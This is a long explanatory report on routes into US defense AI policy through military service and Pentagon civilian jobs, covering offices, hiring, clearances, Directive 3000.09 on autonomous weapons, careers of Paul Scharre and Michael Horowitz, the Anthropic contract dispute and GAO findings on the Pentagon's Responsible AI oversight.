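# Military service and Pentagon civilian jobs as routes into defense AI policy

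## The posts that shape military AI policy and how people enter them

Defense AI policy consists of the rules and spending decisions that govern how the US military develops, buys, tests and uses artificial intelligence. Officials in the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) make most of this policy, and Congress provides the money and passes the laws they work under. An executive order in September 2025 gave the department a second name, the Department of War, but only Congress can change its legal name. Some of the people who shape defense AI policy began their careers in the military, and others began in civilian jobs at the department.

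Military AI policy takes several forms. Directives are standing instructions to the whole department. The best known in this field is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Strategies state priorities but usually have little effect until a budget funds them. *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts federal spending on autonomous military applications in 2024 at about $11 billion, though the figure rests on the Pentagon's budget request and actual spending may differ. Purchasing rules determine how quickly a software company can sell to the military and on what terms. Testers establish whether a system works before troops depend on it, and military lawyers review new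 weapons for compliance with the law of war.

### Who holds which power

Department-wide policy comes mainly from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the largely civilian staff around the Secretary. USAJOBS, the federal government's jobs site, describes OSD as the Secretary's principal staff for policy development, planning, resource management and program evaluation. The work involves a lot of reading and redrafting other people's plans. One USAJOBS notice for an OSD policy post lists the "study, review, and adjustment" of strategies, concepts, programs and budgets first among its typical assignments.

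Within OSD, the emerging capabilities policy office has dealt most directly with autonomous weapons. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023) reported that its staff assess how AI and biotechnology are changing warfare and use that to work out how best to deter conflict. Michael Horowitz, an academic from the University of Pennsylvania, became its director in April 2022. He told Breaking Defense that the revision of Directive 3000.09 was an effort to clarify the language for readers inside and outside the Pentagon.

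The department created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to lead the adoption of AI, and renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer* describes how a 2022 memo from the then Deputy Secretary, Kathleen Hicks, divided responsibilities. The chief information officer kept the core computing infrastructure, the under secretary for research and engineering set technology strategy, and the new office gave policy guidance for the AI that ran on the infrastructure. The office's mission is to speed up adoption. CDAO's *Chief AI Architect*, an advertisement for a senior engineer, says, "This isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability." Someone who wants to argue about whether the military should field a given weapon at all would probably be better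 placed in OSD's policy offices.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into military use, works on the purchasing side. Its February 2025 job notice, *Deputy Director of Policy*, describes someone who weighs the costs and benefits of existing policies, regulations and statutes and proposes new ones where the old ones hinder the unit. Relevant experience includes acquisition methods, export controls and foreign investment review. The job carries easily underrated influence over how fast purchases move and who can sell to the military.

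Testing has its own office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress established it by statute, and its director reports to both Congress and the Secretary, according to a USAJOBS notice for a deputy director. Reporting to both gives testers some independence from the people who want a system fielded. The deputy director's job includes scouting for new technologies such as AI-enabled systems.

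The military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) train the people and buy most of the equipment, so a colonel running a program can decide in practice how to apply a directive where it is vague. The Joint Staff supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President's senior military adviser. Its officers write joint doctrine and advise on what the forces need, but they do not command troops.

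The House and Senate Armed Services committees oversee military AI and write the annual defense authorization act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Beyond Export Controls* counts more than 30 provisions on AI across the two chambers' versions of that bill in 2025. The Appropriations committees control the funding, and 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* rates them as more important for AI than people often realise. Unlike an OSD analyst, committee staff can put a requirement into law, which a later Secretary can't simply rewrite.

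### The ways in

The routes differ most in how long a person waits before touching policy.

| Way in | Usual wait before policy work | Security clearance | Who can remove the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty officer | About ten years | Nearly always | Commanders can relieve an officer of a post; discharge usually goes to a board |
| Enlisted service | Rarely happens before leaving the military | Varies with the job | Commanders, through discharge proceedings |
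| Reserves | Depends on the civilian career alongside | Varies with the unit | The military, as for active duty |
| Career civil service | None at mid-grade; many years from an entry-level job | Usual in policy offices | Managers, for cause, with a right of appeal after a trial period |
| Political appointment | None, after years spent elsewhere | Usual | The President or the Secretary, at any time |
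| Fellowship or fixed-term hire | Weeks or months | Varies with the host office | The host or sponsor; the term also runs out |
| Congressional staff | Two to three years for fast risers | Needed for classified programs | The member or committee chair, at will |

These are rules of thumb. The figure for officers is ten years because Joint Staff posts go mostly to majors and above (or the naval equivalent), and officers normally reach that rank after about a decade. Lawyers are a partial exception, because a military lawyer may advise on the use of force within a few years. Service also helps later in a career. *Military Service as an Option to Build Career Capital*, an essay by a former Army lawyer, lists a likely security clearance and the hiring preference veterans get by law among the benefits, and losing any say over where one lives or what job one does among the drawbacks.

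The reserves offer a shortcut, but only to the few people who are already senior elsewhere and can get such an appointment. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives directly as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201.

Career civil servants get their jobs on a nonpartisan basis and stay when administrations change. Each administration chooses its political appointees, about 4,000 across the government, and they usually leave when it does. Appointed posts tend to have more influence because appointees set the direction that civil servants carry out, but these posts almost always require ties to the party in the White House. Career posts have become less secure. An executive order of January 2025 revived a plan to move career staff in policy-influencing jobs into a separate category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, without the usual protections against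 dismissal. Drafting AI policy is the kind of job the plan is meant to cover.

Ordinary federal hiring is slow and often fails. Only 51 percent of the jobs on USAJOBS lead to a hire, according to *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*. Pay is also an obstacle. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the gap with private AI salaries deters people from joining and drives out more of them in mid-career. These problems have created interest in special hiring authorities, which let managers recruit outside the standard competition. The department's January 2026 AI strategy called for wider use of them, as did *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

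The newest program is War Force, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026 for young technologists on two-year terms. The Pentagon promised them access to "policymaking and national-scale impact," according to Tucker's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026). It is unclear how much policymaking an engineer will see in two years. War Force's parent program, Tech Force, had about 500 engineers in November 2026, roughly half its first goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

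Security clearances delay almost every route. *Security Clearance Process*, from the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, gives an average of three to four months and a maximum of about a year for Top Secret access with Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the level at which much intelligence material circulates. The Pentagon's times may differ. Investigators look at foreign contacts, drug use, finances and criminal records, among other things. A person whose post requires access can also lose the job if denied a clearance, with little recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears civil servants' appeals cannot review the merits of a clearance denial.

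### One job in the AI office

The CDAO advertised a mid-level job for a strategy and policy analyst at $104,349 to $161,313 a year. The grade was NH-03, equivalent to GS-13 on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. Applicants had to be US citizens and hold or obtain a TS/SCI clearance. The closing date on the posting is June 25, 2025, but the real date is probably later because the text uses the name "Department of War," which came into use that September.

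The analyst researches problems independently, evaluates the office's programs using numbers and interviews, writes up lessons learned, and turns the findings into memos and presentations for senior leaders. Most of this concerns how well the AI office itself works. An earlier CDAO advertisement, which closed in March 2024, was for a policy and strategy analyst at the same level but with broader duties. That analyst would formulate AI strategy and policy, coordinate it across the department, and advise senior leaders on "complex and/or contentious" questions. Two advertisements are too few to show a trend, and the jobs may have been in different teams. But "policy analyst" can mean either kind of job, so applicants have reason to read the listed duties closely.

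The office recruited for the 2024 post under a special statutory hiring authority for cyber personnel, which let it skip the standard competition. The authority also meant that the person hired had no right to convert to the ordinary competitive service and could face a three-year trial period.

### The career advisers' case

One argument for working in such places is that they have formal power. The Defense Department "funds and deploys autonomous weapons," as 80,000 Hours put it, while think tanks can only persuade. Another is that many good ideas fail because nobody inside government works out how to implement them, and senior officials rely on specialists, including fairly junior ones.

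Career capital is the knowledge, contacts, skills and credentials that a person carries from one job into later work. The advice is to build it early, even in posts unrelated to AI, and use it later. This fits the idea of policy windows, the short periods when a crisis or a scheduled review makes change possible and the people already in place get to shape it. Horowitz had been in his post for about nine months when the revised Directive 3000.09 came out in January 2023. Someone who started applying for federal jobs when the revision became news would have been too late to shape it.

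The advisers suggest fellowships as a way around slow hiring. Programs such as Horizon and TechCongress place people in government offices for a limited time. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announced another, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to move experienced people into federal offices more quickly.

The evidence for all this is mostly interviews and judgment. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) uses a simple model in which the average federal employee in Washington spends 6 percent of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the layer just below the appointees. It also divides the discretionary budget among the senior officials, which gives about $142 million each per year, but treats this figure as closer to an upper bound because several people share control of the same money. Mid-level and senior officials told 80,000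 Hours about large successes that it could not check. Officials also made the more modest and believable claim that they had stopped harmful policies more often than they had brought about remarkably good ones.

80,000 Hours is more cautious about the Defense Department than its general advice suggests. The November 2025 guide names Defense among the especially promising options, but elsewhere 80,000 Hours lists it with a warning of "significant potential for harm" and says it hasn't recommended many roles there. One harm it describes is giving the impression that risks are under control when they aren't, which a safety-minded person in a military AI post could easily do without meaning to. It also advises against low-level civil service jobs as a first step in any department, because promotion takes so long.

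Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free site run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, explains how the department works, along with many other agencies. Horizon's audio series *US Federal Agency Profiles* includes a guide to the whole department from August 2024 and one to OSD from October 2024. The guides are a reasonable place to learn the structure and the budget process, but names and reporting lines have changed since then.

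80,000 Hours suggests that anyone who expects the key AI decisions within three to five years should favor paths that reach AI work soon. By that reasoning, joining the Army in 2026 to reach the Joint Staff in the late 2030s is a poor plan for influencing AI policy, though it may have other merits. The calculation is quite different for someone who has already served.

### Influence and speech

An official who drafts a rule gives up much of the freedom to argue about it in public. Civilian staff may write in their own names, but they may not use their titles to suggest that the department agrees, and they need clearance to publish on military matters. Commissioned officers are also subject to Article 88 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which makes it a crime for them to use contemptuous words against the President, Congress or the Secretary of Defense.

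Anyone with SCI access signs a lifelong agreement to submit any writing that contains or may derive from SCI for review before showing it to anyone without clearance. The government has 30 working days to respond. For former Pentagon staff, the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review handles the review. It is meant to catch classified material, and a passage may not be cut just because it is critical, but a month's delay is a real drawback for someone commenting on a fast-moving issue. The penalty for skipping review can be heavy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified.

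The lobbying limits are narrower than people tend to assume. Section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars former officers and civilian officials from representing anyone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or lawsuit, in which they took part personally and substantially. The bar lasts two years for specific matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year of service. A general policy does not count as a specific matter, so a GS-13 analyst who helped write a directive on autonomy could leave and immediately lobby against it, as long as the argument used nothing classified. Section 207 does not apply to enlisted members.

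Senior officials face more restrictions. For one year after they leave, Section 207 also bars generals, admirals and higher-paid civilian officials from contacting their old department to influence it on someone else's behalf. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 added a ban on lobbying the executive branch about Defense Department matters, which lasts one year for one- and two-star officers and civilians of similar rank, and two years for those above them. Officials who served in certain key roles, such as program manager, on a contract worth more than $10 million generally cannot take pay from that contractor for a year.

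## Paul Scharre, from Army Ranger to autonomous weapons policy to CNAS

Paul Scharre is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy. He led the working group that wrote Directive 3000.09, and he is probably the best-known soldier to become an authority on military AI. He started in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, where he led a reconnaissance team and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his CNAS staff biography, *Paul Scharre*.

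That job did not involve policy. The biography lists the Ranger Indoctrination Program, an entry course for enlisted soldiers, and Scharre moved into policy work only by leaving the Army for a civilian job in OSD. He worked there from 2008 to 2013, according to Just Security's *Paul Scharre*. He worked on drones and directed energy weapons, such as lasers, and helped draft the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review and the 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance. By 2013 he was special assistant to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose office is responsible for Directive 3000.09. He had influenced a department-wide rule after about four years in OSD, far less time than most officers wait for a first policy post.

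Scharre also made contacts at OSD. He joined CNAS as a fellow in 2014, took over its technology program in 2017 and became vice president and director of studies in April 2021. When CNAS (2021) announced that promotion, its board chair, Michèle Flournoy, praised him as someone she had worked alongside for many years. Flournoy co-founded CNAS and was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from 2009 to 2012, while Scharre was in OSD. At CNAS he was free to argue in public, and he published *Army of None* (2018), on autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), on AI and national power. He has also testified before both Armed Services committees.

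### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Little about the working group's meetings is public, but the original directive it produced shows how many offices it had to satisfy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) assigns duties to ten sets of officials, from the under secretaries to the head of public affairs. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed it on November 21, 2012.

Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate." On top of the usual testing and legal checks, it requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts four groups of weapons from this extra review:

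- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same proviso
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

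The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that the Navy has deployed since 1980. An operator normally controls it, but if more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode in which it picks its own targets and fires at them. This mode makes it an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against incoming objects under an operator's supervision.

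Suppose the Navy wants a missile that flies to a stretch of ocean, searches with an AI-driven sensor and attacks whatever it classifies as an enemy warship, with no way to call it off. None of the exemptions covers it. Engineers may still research, prototype and experiment with the missile, since the directive does not regulate those activities. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the test plans are realistic and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The missile must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request instructions. After testing and a full legal review, the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman must approve it again,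 this time with the under secretary for acquisition. If the Navy later makes substantial changes to the missile's algorithm or target list, it needs both approvals again. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review's requirements, except for the legal review.

The Navy once had something close to this missile. In a 2018 talk, published as the Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, Scharre described the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which flew a search pattern over the horizon to look for Soviet ships. The Navy retired it in the 1990s. People familiar with the weapon told Scharre it was hard to say when anyone would use it, because there was little reason to fire an expensive missile that couldn't be recovered if you didn't know where the ships were.

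Scharre clearly wrote the review procedure, but outsiders can't easily tell how often officials have used it, what they have turned down, or how it has affected any actual weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons.

### The professor who rewrote it

Michael Horowitz, the academic whose office produced the 2023 revision, had held a fellowship at the Pentagon in 2013. The department had to cancel, extend or revise the directive after ten years, and Horowitz also thought people had misread it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), an article for the defense site War on the Rocks, he recalls that advocacy groups seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots in the Pentagon's basement, while many people inside the building thought the directive banned such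 weapons.

He told Breaking Defense at the time that the revision was "not a major policy change." Scharre went through the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and largely agreed, though he pointed out several important changes.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same words |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
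| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Exempt defensive systems | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms, with people on site | Also those controlled from elsewhere, and those protecting uncrewed vehicles |
| Modified weapons | Further testing | A new senior review if the changes are substantial |

The changes loosen the policy in some places and tighten it in others. Scharre called the testing language softer and noted that the military could now put a supervised weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval. But he read the new geographic limit as ruling out weapons that roam without bounds, and he thought the rule on modified weapons was especially significant. He also welcomed a requirement to record, during acquisition, why a weapon does not need the review; the old version did not require anyone to ask whether it did.

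An academic with no combat record therefore got control of the same document and kept its core. But he and Scharre had written together about human control of weapons in 2015, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

### Where the directive stands

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the memorandum also requires the directive to be reviewed every year, its first fixed review cycle. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in Iraq as a Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks to American troops and allies if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced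 human judgment.

The deadline fell on September 3. On September 23 Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still treated the 2023 review as current policy, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement since. They also describe a problem any new version will face. Models work better when engineers retrain them on fresh battlefield data, but the testing a review requires can take longer than building the next model. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms so that review runs alongside development.

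Congress may write parts of the directive into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to codify the existing review process. Its bill also specifies what human judgment requires, including ways to supervise a weapon and to stop it. The House committee's version deferred more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

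The directive also misses much of what the military now does with AI, because it covers weapons but not other software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A system that suggests targets to people is not a weapon under the directive. CSIS wants the department to treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors a more modest update of the definitions.

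### What combat service added

The value of Scharre's military service is easier to see in how he argues and how people introduce him than in his access. Horowitz, who ran the responsible office, had the same kind of access. At the Carnegie Council in 2018, the host told the audience there was "no question" that Scharre's time as a Ranger had influenced his ideas for the US guidelines.

He then told a story he has used often. His sniper team was on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border, looking for Taliban fighters, when a girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around them with a couple of goats. The team heard a radio chirping and later realized she had been reporting their position. Fighters arrived soon afterwards. When the soldiers discussed what they would do next time, they considered stopping and searching a civilian, but nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre says shooting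 her would have been legal, because she was scouting for the enemy, but wrong. He concludes that a machine programmed to follow the laws of war "would have killed this little girl."

The story is powerful, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The law may have permitted the shot, but it did not require it, so a machine could comply with the law and hold its fire. The legal premise is also open to dispute, because Scharre called the girl a combatant, whereas most lawyers would probably call her a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, force against such a person should not exceed what is necessary, and a sniper team could surely have caught a small child. A law professor who made the same argument would probably have faced these objections at once. The story does show, more narrowly, that soldiers refrain from killing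 people for reasons that aren't in any rulebook, and designers might not think to build those reasons in.

Some experimental evidence suggests that military leaders' views influence public opinion. In *Listening to the Generals* (2013), published by CNAS, Jim Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver told some survey respondents that senior military leaders supported or opposed an intervention abroad. Military opposition lowered public support by seven percentage points, while military backing raised it by three. But the experiment concerned top commanders and decisions about war, so it is little guide to how far people, let alone congressional staff, defer to a former team leader on the design of AI.

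### Framing bias

The worry about framing bias is that people shaped by the military ask how to field a weapon and stop asking whether to. The directive looks like a good example, since it prohibits no type of weapon and everything in it concerns the conditions for approval.

Two days before Carter signed the 2012 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The next year, Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive as the first national policy of its kind, but objected that its central phrase was vague, that senior officials could waive the review, that the policy could lapse within ten years, and that it didn't bind agencies outside the Defense Department, such as the CIA. It also found the 2023 version inadequate, arguing that an internal policy can't substitute for a treaty that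 requires meaningful human control and prohibits autonomous weapons that target people.

Horowitz worries about nearly the opposite. He argues that three myths about the directive are slowing the military down: that it bans autonomous weapons, requires a human "in the loop," and restricts research and prototypes. The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop," and he says his office left them out on purpose. In his view, a commander who authorizes an attack and an operator who launches the missile have exercised the necessary judgment, even if nobody can stop the missile afterwards. Human Rights Watch objects to that kind of arrangement, so the two sides disagree about both what human control means and whether the current rules ensure it.

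Scharre stands somewhere between them. In *Army of None* he doubts that a ban on all autonomous weapons would hold, and treats a narrower ban on weapons that target people as more achievable. In a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs* he argued for limits of this sort, including a minimum standard of human control. The veteran has thus shown more public interest in prohibiting a class of weapons than the professor, who has put more effort into clearing obstacles to fielding them. Any framing bias seems to come at least as much from holding the Pentagon job as from having served. Scharre has said that some of the people most resistant to autonomy are in uniform, such as naval aviators who did not want a stealth combat drone. Two careers are too few to settle this, and both men had long worked on the assumption that the US would build some of these weapons.

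A related worry is that a carefully written rule makes decisions look safer than they are when the people who wrote it don't control those decisions. In June 2026 a Defense Department official assured NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop." Horowitz had tried to correct that misreading a year earlier, and the department was now using it to reassure the public. The phrase about appropriate human judgment has also been central to the US position at the United Nations. Before a November 2026 conference in Geneva, Edwards reported that the US was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty (*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). The conference ended with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

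CNAS, Scharre's employer, takes money from weapons makers, including Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Boeing. Ben Freeman of the Center for International Policy counted about $8.9 million in grants to CNAS from the US government and defense contractors between 2014 and 2019, the second-highest total among 50 leading think tanks, though far behind RAND. CNAS publishes lists of its donors, takes no institutional positions and says that it keeps sole editorial control of its research. It has also received grants for AI work from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, which may influence it in the opposite direction from the defense money. None of this shows that a donor changed anything Scharre wrote, but funding can affect which projects a think tank takes on, and an editorial policy does little to prevent that.

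### The Anthropic dispute

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response in February and March unprecedented. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 then called for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

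A group of retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, also sided with the company, although he had more reason than most to back the Pentagon. He ran Project Maven, the drone-footage analysis program that Google abandoned in 2018 after its employees protested, and then became the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the CDAO later absorbed. He wrote in February 2026 that he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google, and he called Anthropic's limits reasonable.

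Shanahan's criticism of his old department carried weight partly because a general is hard to dismiss as naive about war. But both sides included veterans, since Hegseth had served in Iraq and Afghanistan as a National Guard officer. Shanahan argued that no current language model is fit to run an autonomous weapon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said much the same. That objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, and it leaves open whether a machine should make such choices at all.

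## Working inside the Pentagon's AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit

The Pentagon first put one office in charge of AI in June 2018, when it set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Jack Shanahan went on to lead. The center sat under the chief information officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Much of its early work had little to do with combat. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) lists work on equipment maintenance, disaster relief, troops' health and the department's own business processes.

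In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a higher-ranking office to replace the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over in 2022, and its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion."

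### What a lower rank changes

Suppose an analyst in the AI office concludes that a targeting tool needs another round of testing, and the Army disagrees. Under the old arrangement, the analyst's chief could take the dispute directly to the Deputy Secretary, who can overrule the Army. Now the chief must first persuade the under secretary, who may drop the point, soften it or trade it for something else. Each added layer brings in another person who can lose interest, which affects junior staff most because their work already goes through several people.

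Shanahan thought the move would also affect how the rest of the military treated the office, saying that "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Feinberg defended the move in his memo, arguing that a single chain of command would join research to deployment and settle who pays for the big AI platforms. DIU's history partly supports Shanahan's view. DIU once reported to the same under secretary, and senior defense officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence." Congress then required DIU's director to report directly to the Secretary.

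But the AI office has also gained powers since its demotion. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth authorized it to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary. A staff member can therefore probably get data from a reluctant agency more easily than in 2023, but someone who wants to slow a project down will find it harder unless the under secretary agrees.

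The office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI." According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department said existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. The new name does not change any AI law or regulation.

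The office did become less open about its leadership. Before the renaming, the CDAO website named deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise work and policy, along with the directors of its largest programs. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and Stanley's principal deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. An anonymous source said Maven's director had left that post and that several other senior jobs were empty. So an applicant for a policy job there can't easily find out who their boss would be, or whether the office still has a deputy for policy.

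### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, began examining the office's safety work in September 2024 and reported on October 14, 2026. The report covered Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making military AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. The approach is based on five ethical principles from 2020, one of which requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

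GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the AI office writes guidance and provides tools, while the military services and agencies carry out most of the work. Within the office, a Responsible AI Division handles assessment and monitoring, and a Policy Branch drafts AI policy and tests uses of AI against existing rules to find gaps. Officials told GAO in February 2026 that the department had reported 378 uses of AI. They thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

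The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts that month. A 2023 memo had approved the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring that followed the August 2025 move. With three staff, the division had 126 reported uses per person. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem, since the services have their own Responsible AI leads, but three people can still review few of these uses closely.

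The department also had a Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies could work through shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks during the gap, and that the Air Force struggled to learn about other components' practices while building its own oversight. The council resumed without a charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

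GAO also surveyed ten components between June 12 and August 14, 2025: the five services, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one use of AI. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to. However, four respondents said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use.

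Ten cases can't show how common these gaps are across the department, as GAO cautioned. The survey ended before Hegseth's strategy came out, so it provides little evidence of the strategy's effects. The council stopped meeting before the Trump administration took office, and some of the neglect clearly began under leaders who spoke warmly about responsible AI.

### The January 2026 strategy and the test office

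The strategy (Department of War, 2026) is a six-page memo from Hegseth, dated January 9. In its passage on Responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" and says the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." This is the policy behind the dispute with Anthropic. It shifts the meaning of Responsible AI from what the department should check before trusting a system to which limits a vendor may impose on the department.

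The memo instructs the AI office's staff to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it and to arrange for vendors' newest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. Staff must also measure the leading projects by speed of deployment, and the department will base future funding mainly on usage and mission impact. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend. The under secretary who now supervises the office also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Most of the Responsible AI program rests on department memos, so the board could presumably waive most of it.

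Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the memo never mentions ethical use. The memo also left the department's earlier policies on human control in place without reaffirming them, and the article raised the concern that commanders would interpret those policies differently or ignore them.

The emphasis on speed had some precedent. In slides from February 2024, the acting chief of Responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, and a naval intelligence officer, Michael Hanna, presented Responsible AI as something that "removes barriers to innovation and adoption" (Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*). That was probably a sensible way to win over hurried program managers, but it also left the division with a weak argument for any check that only slows things down.

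The testers under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation should be harder to sideline, since a statute established their office. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any function not required by law. He called its work partly redundant and put the savings at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) tabulates the effect on authorized civilian posts.

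| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

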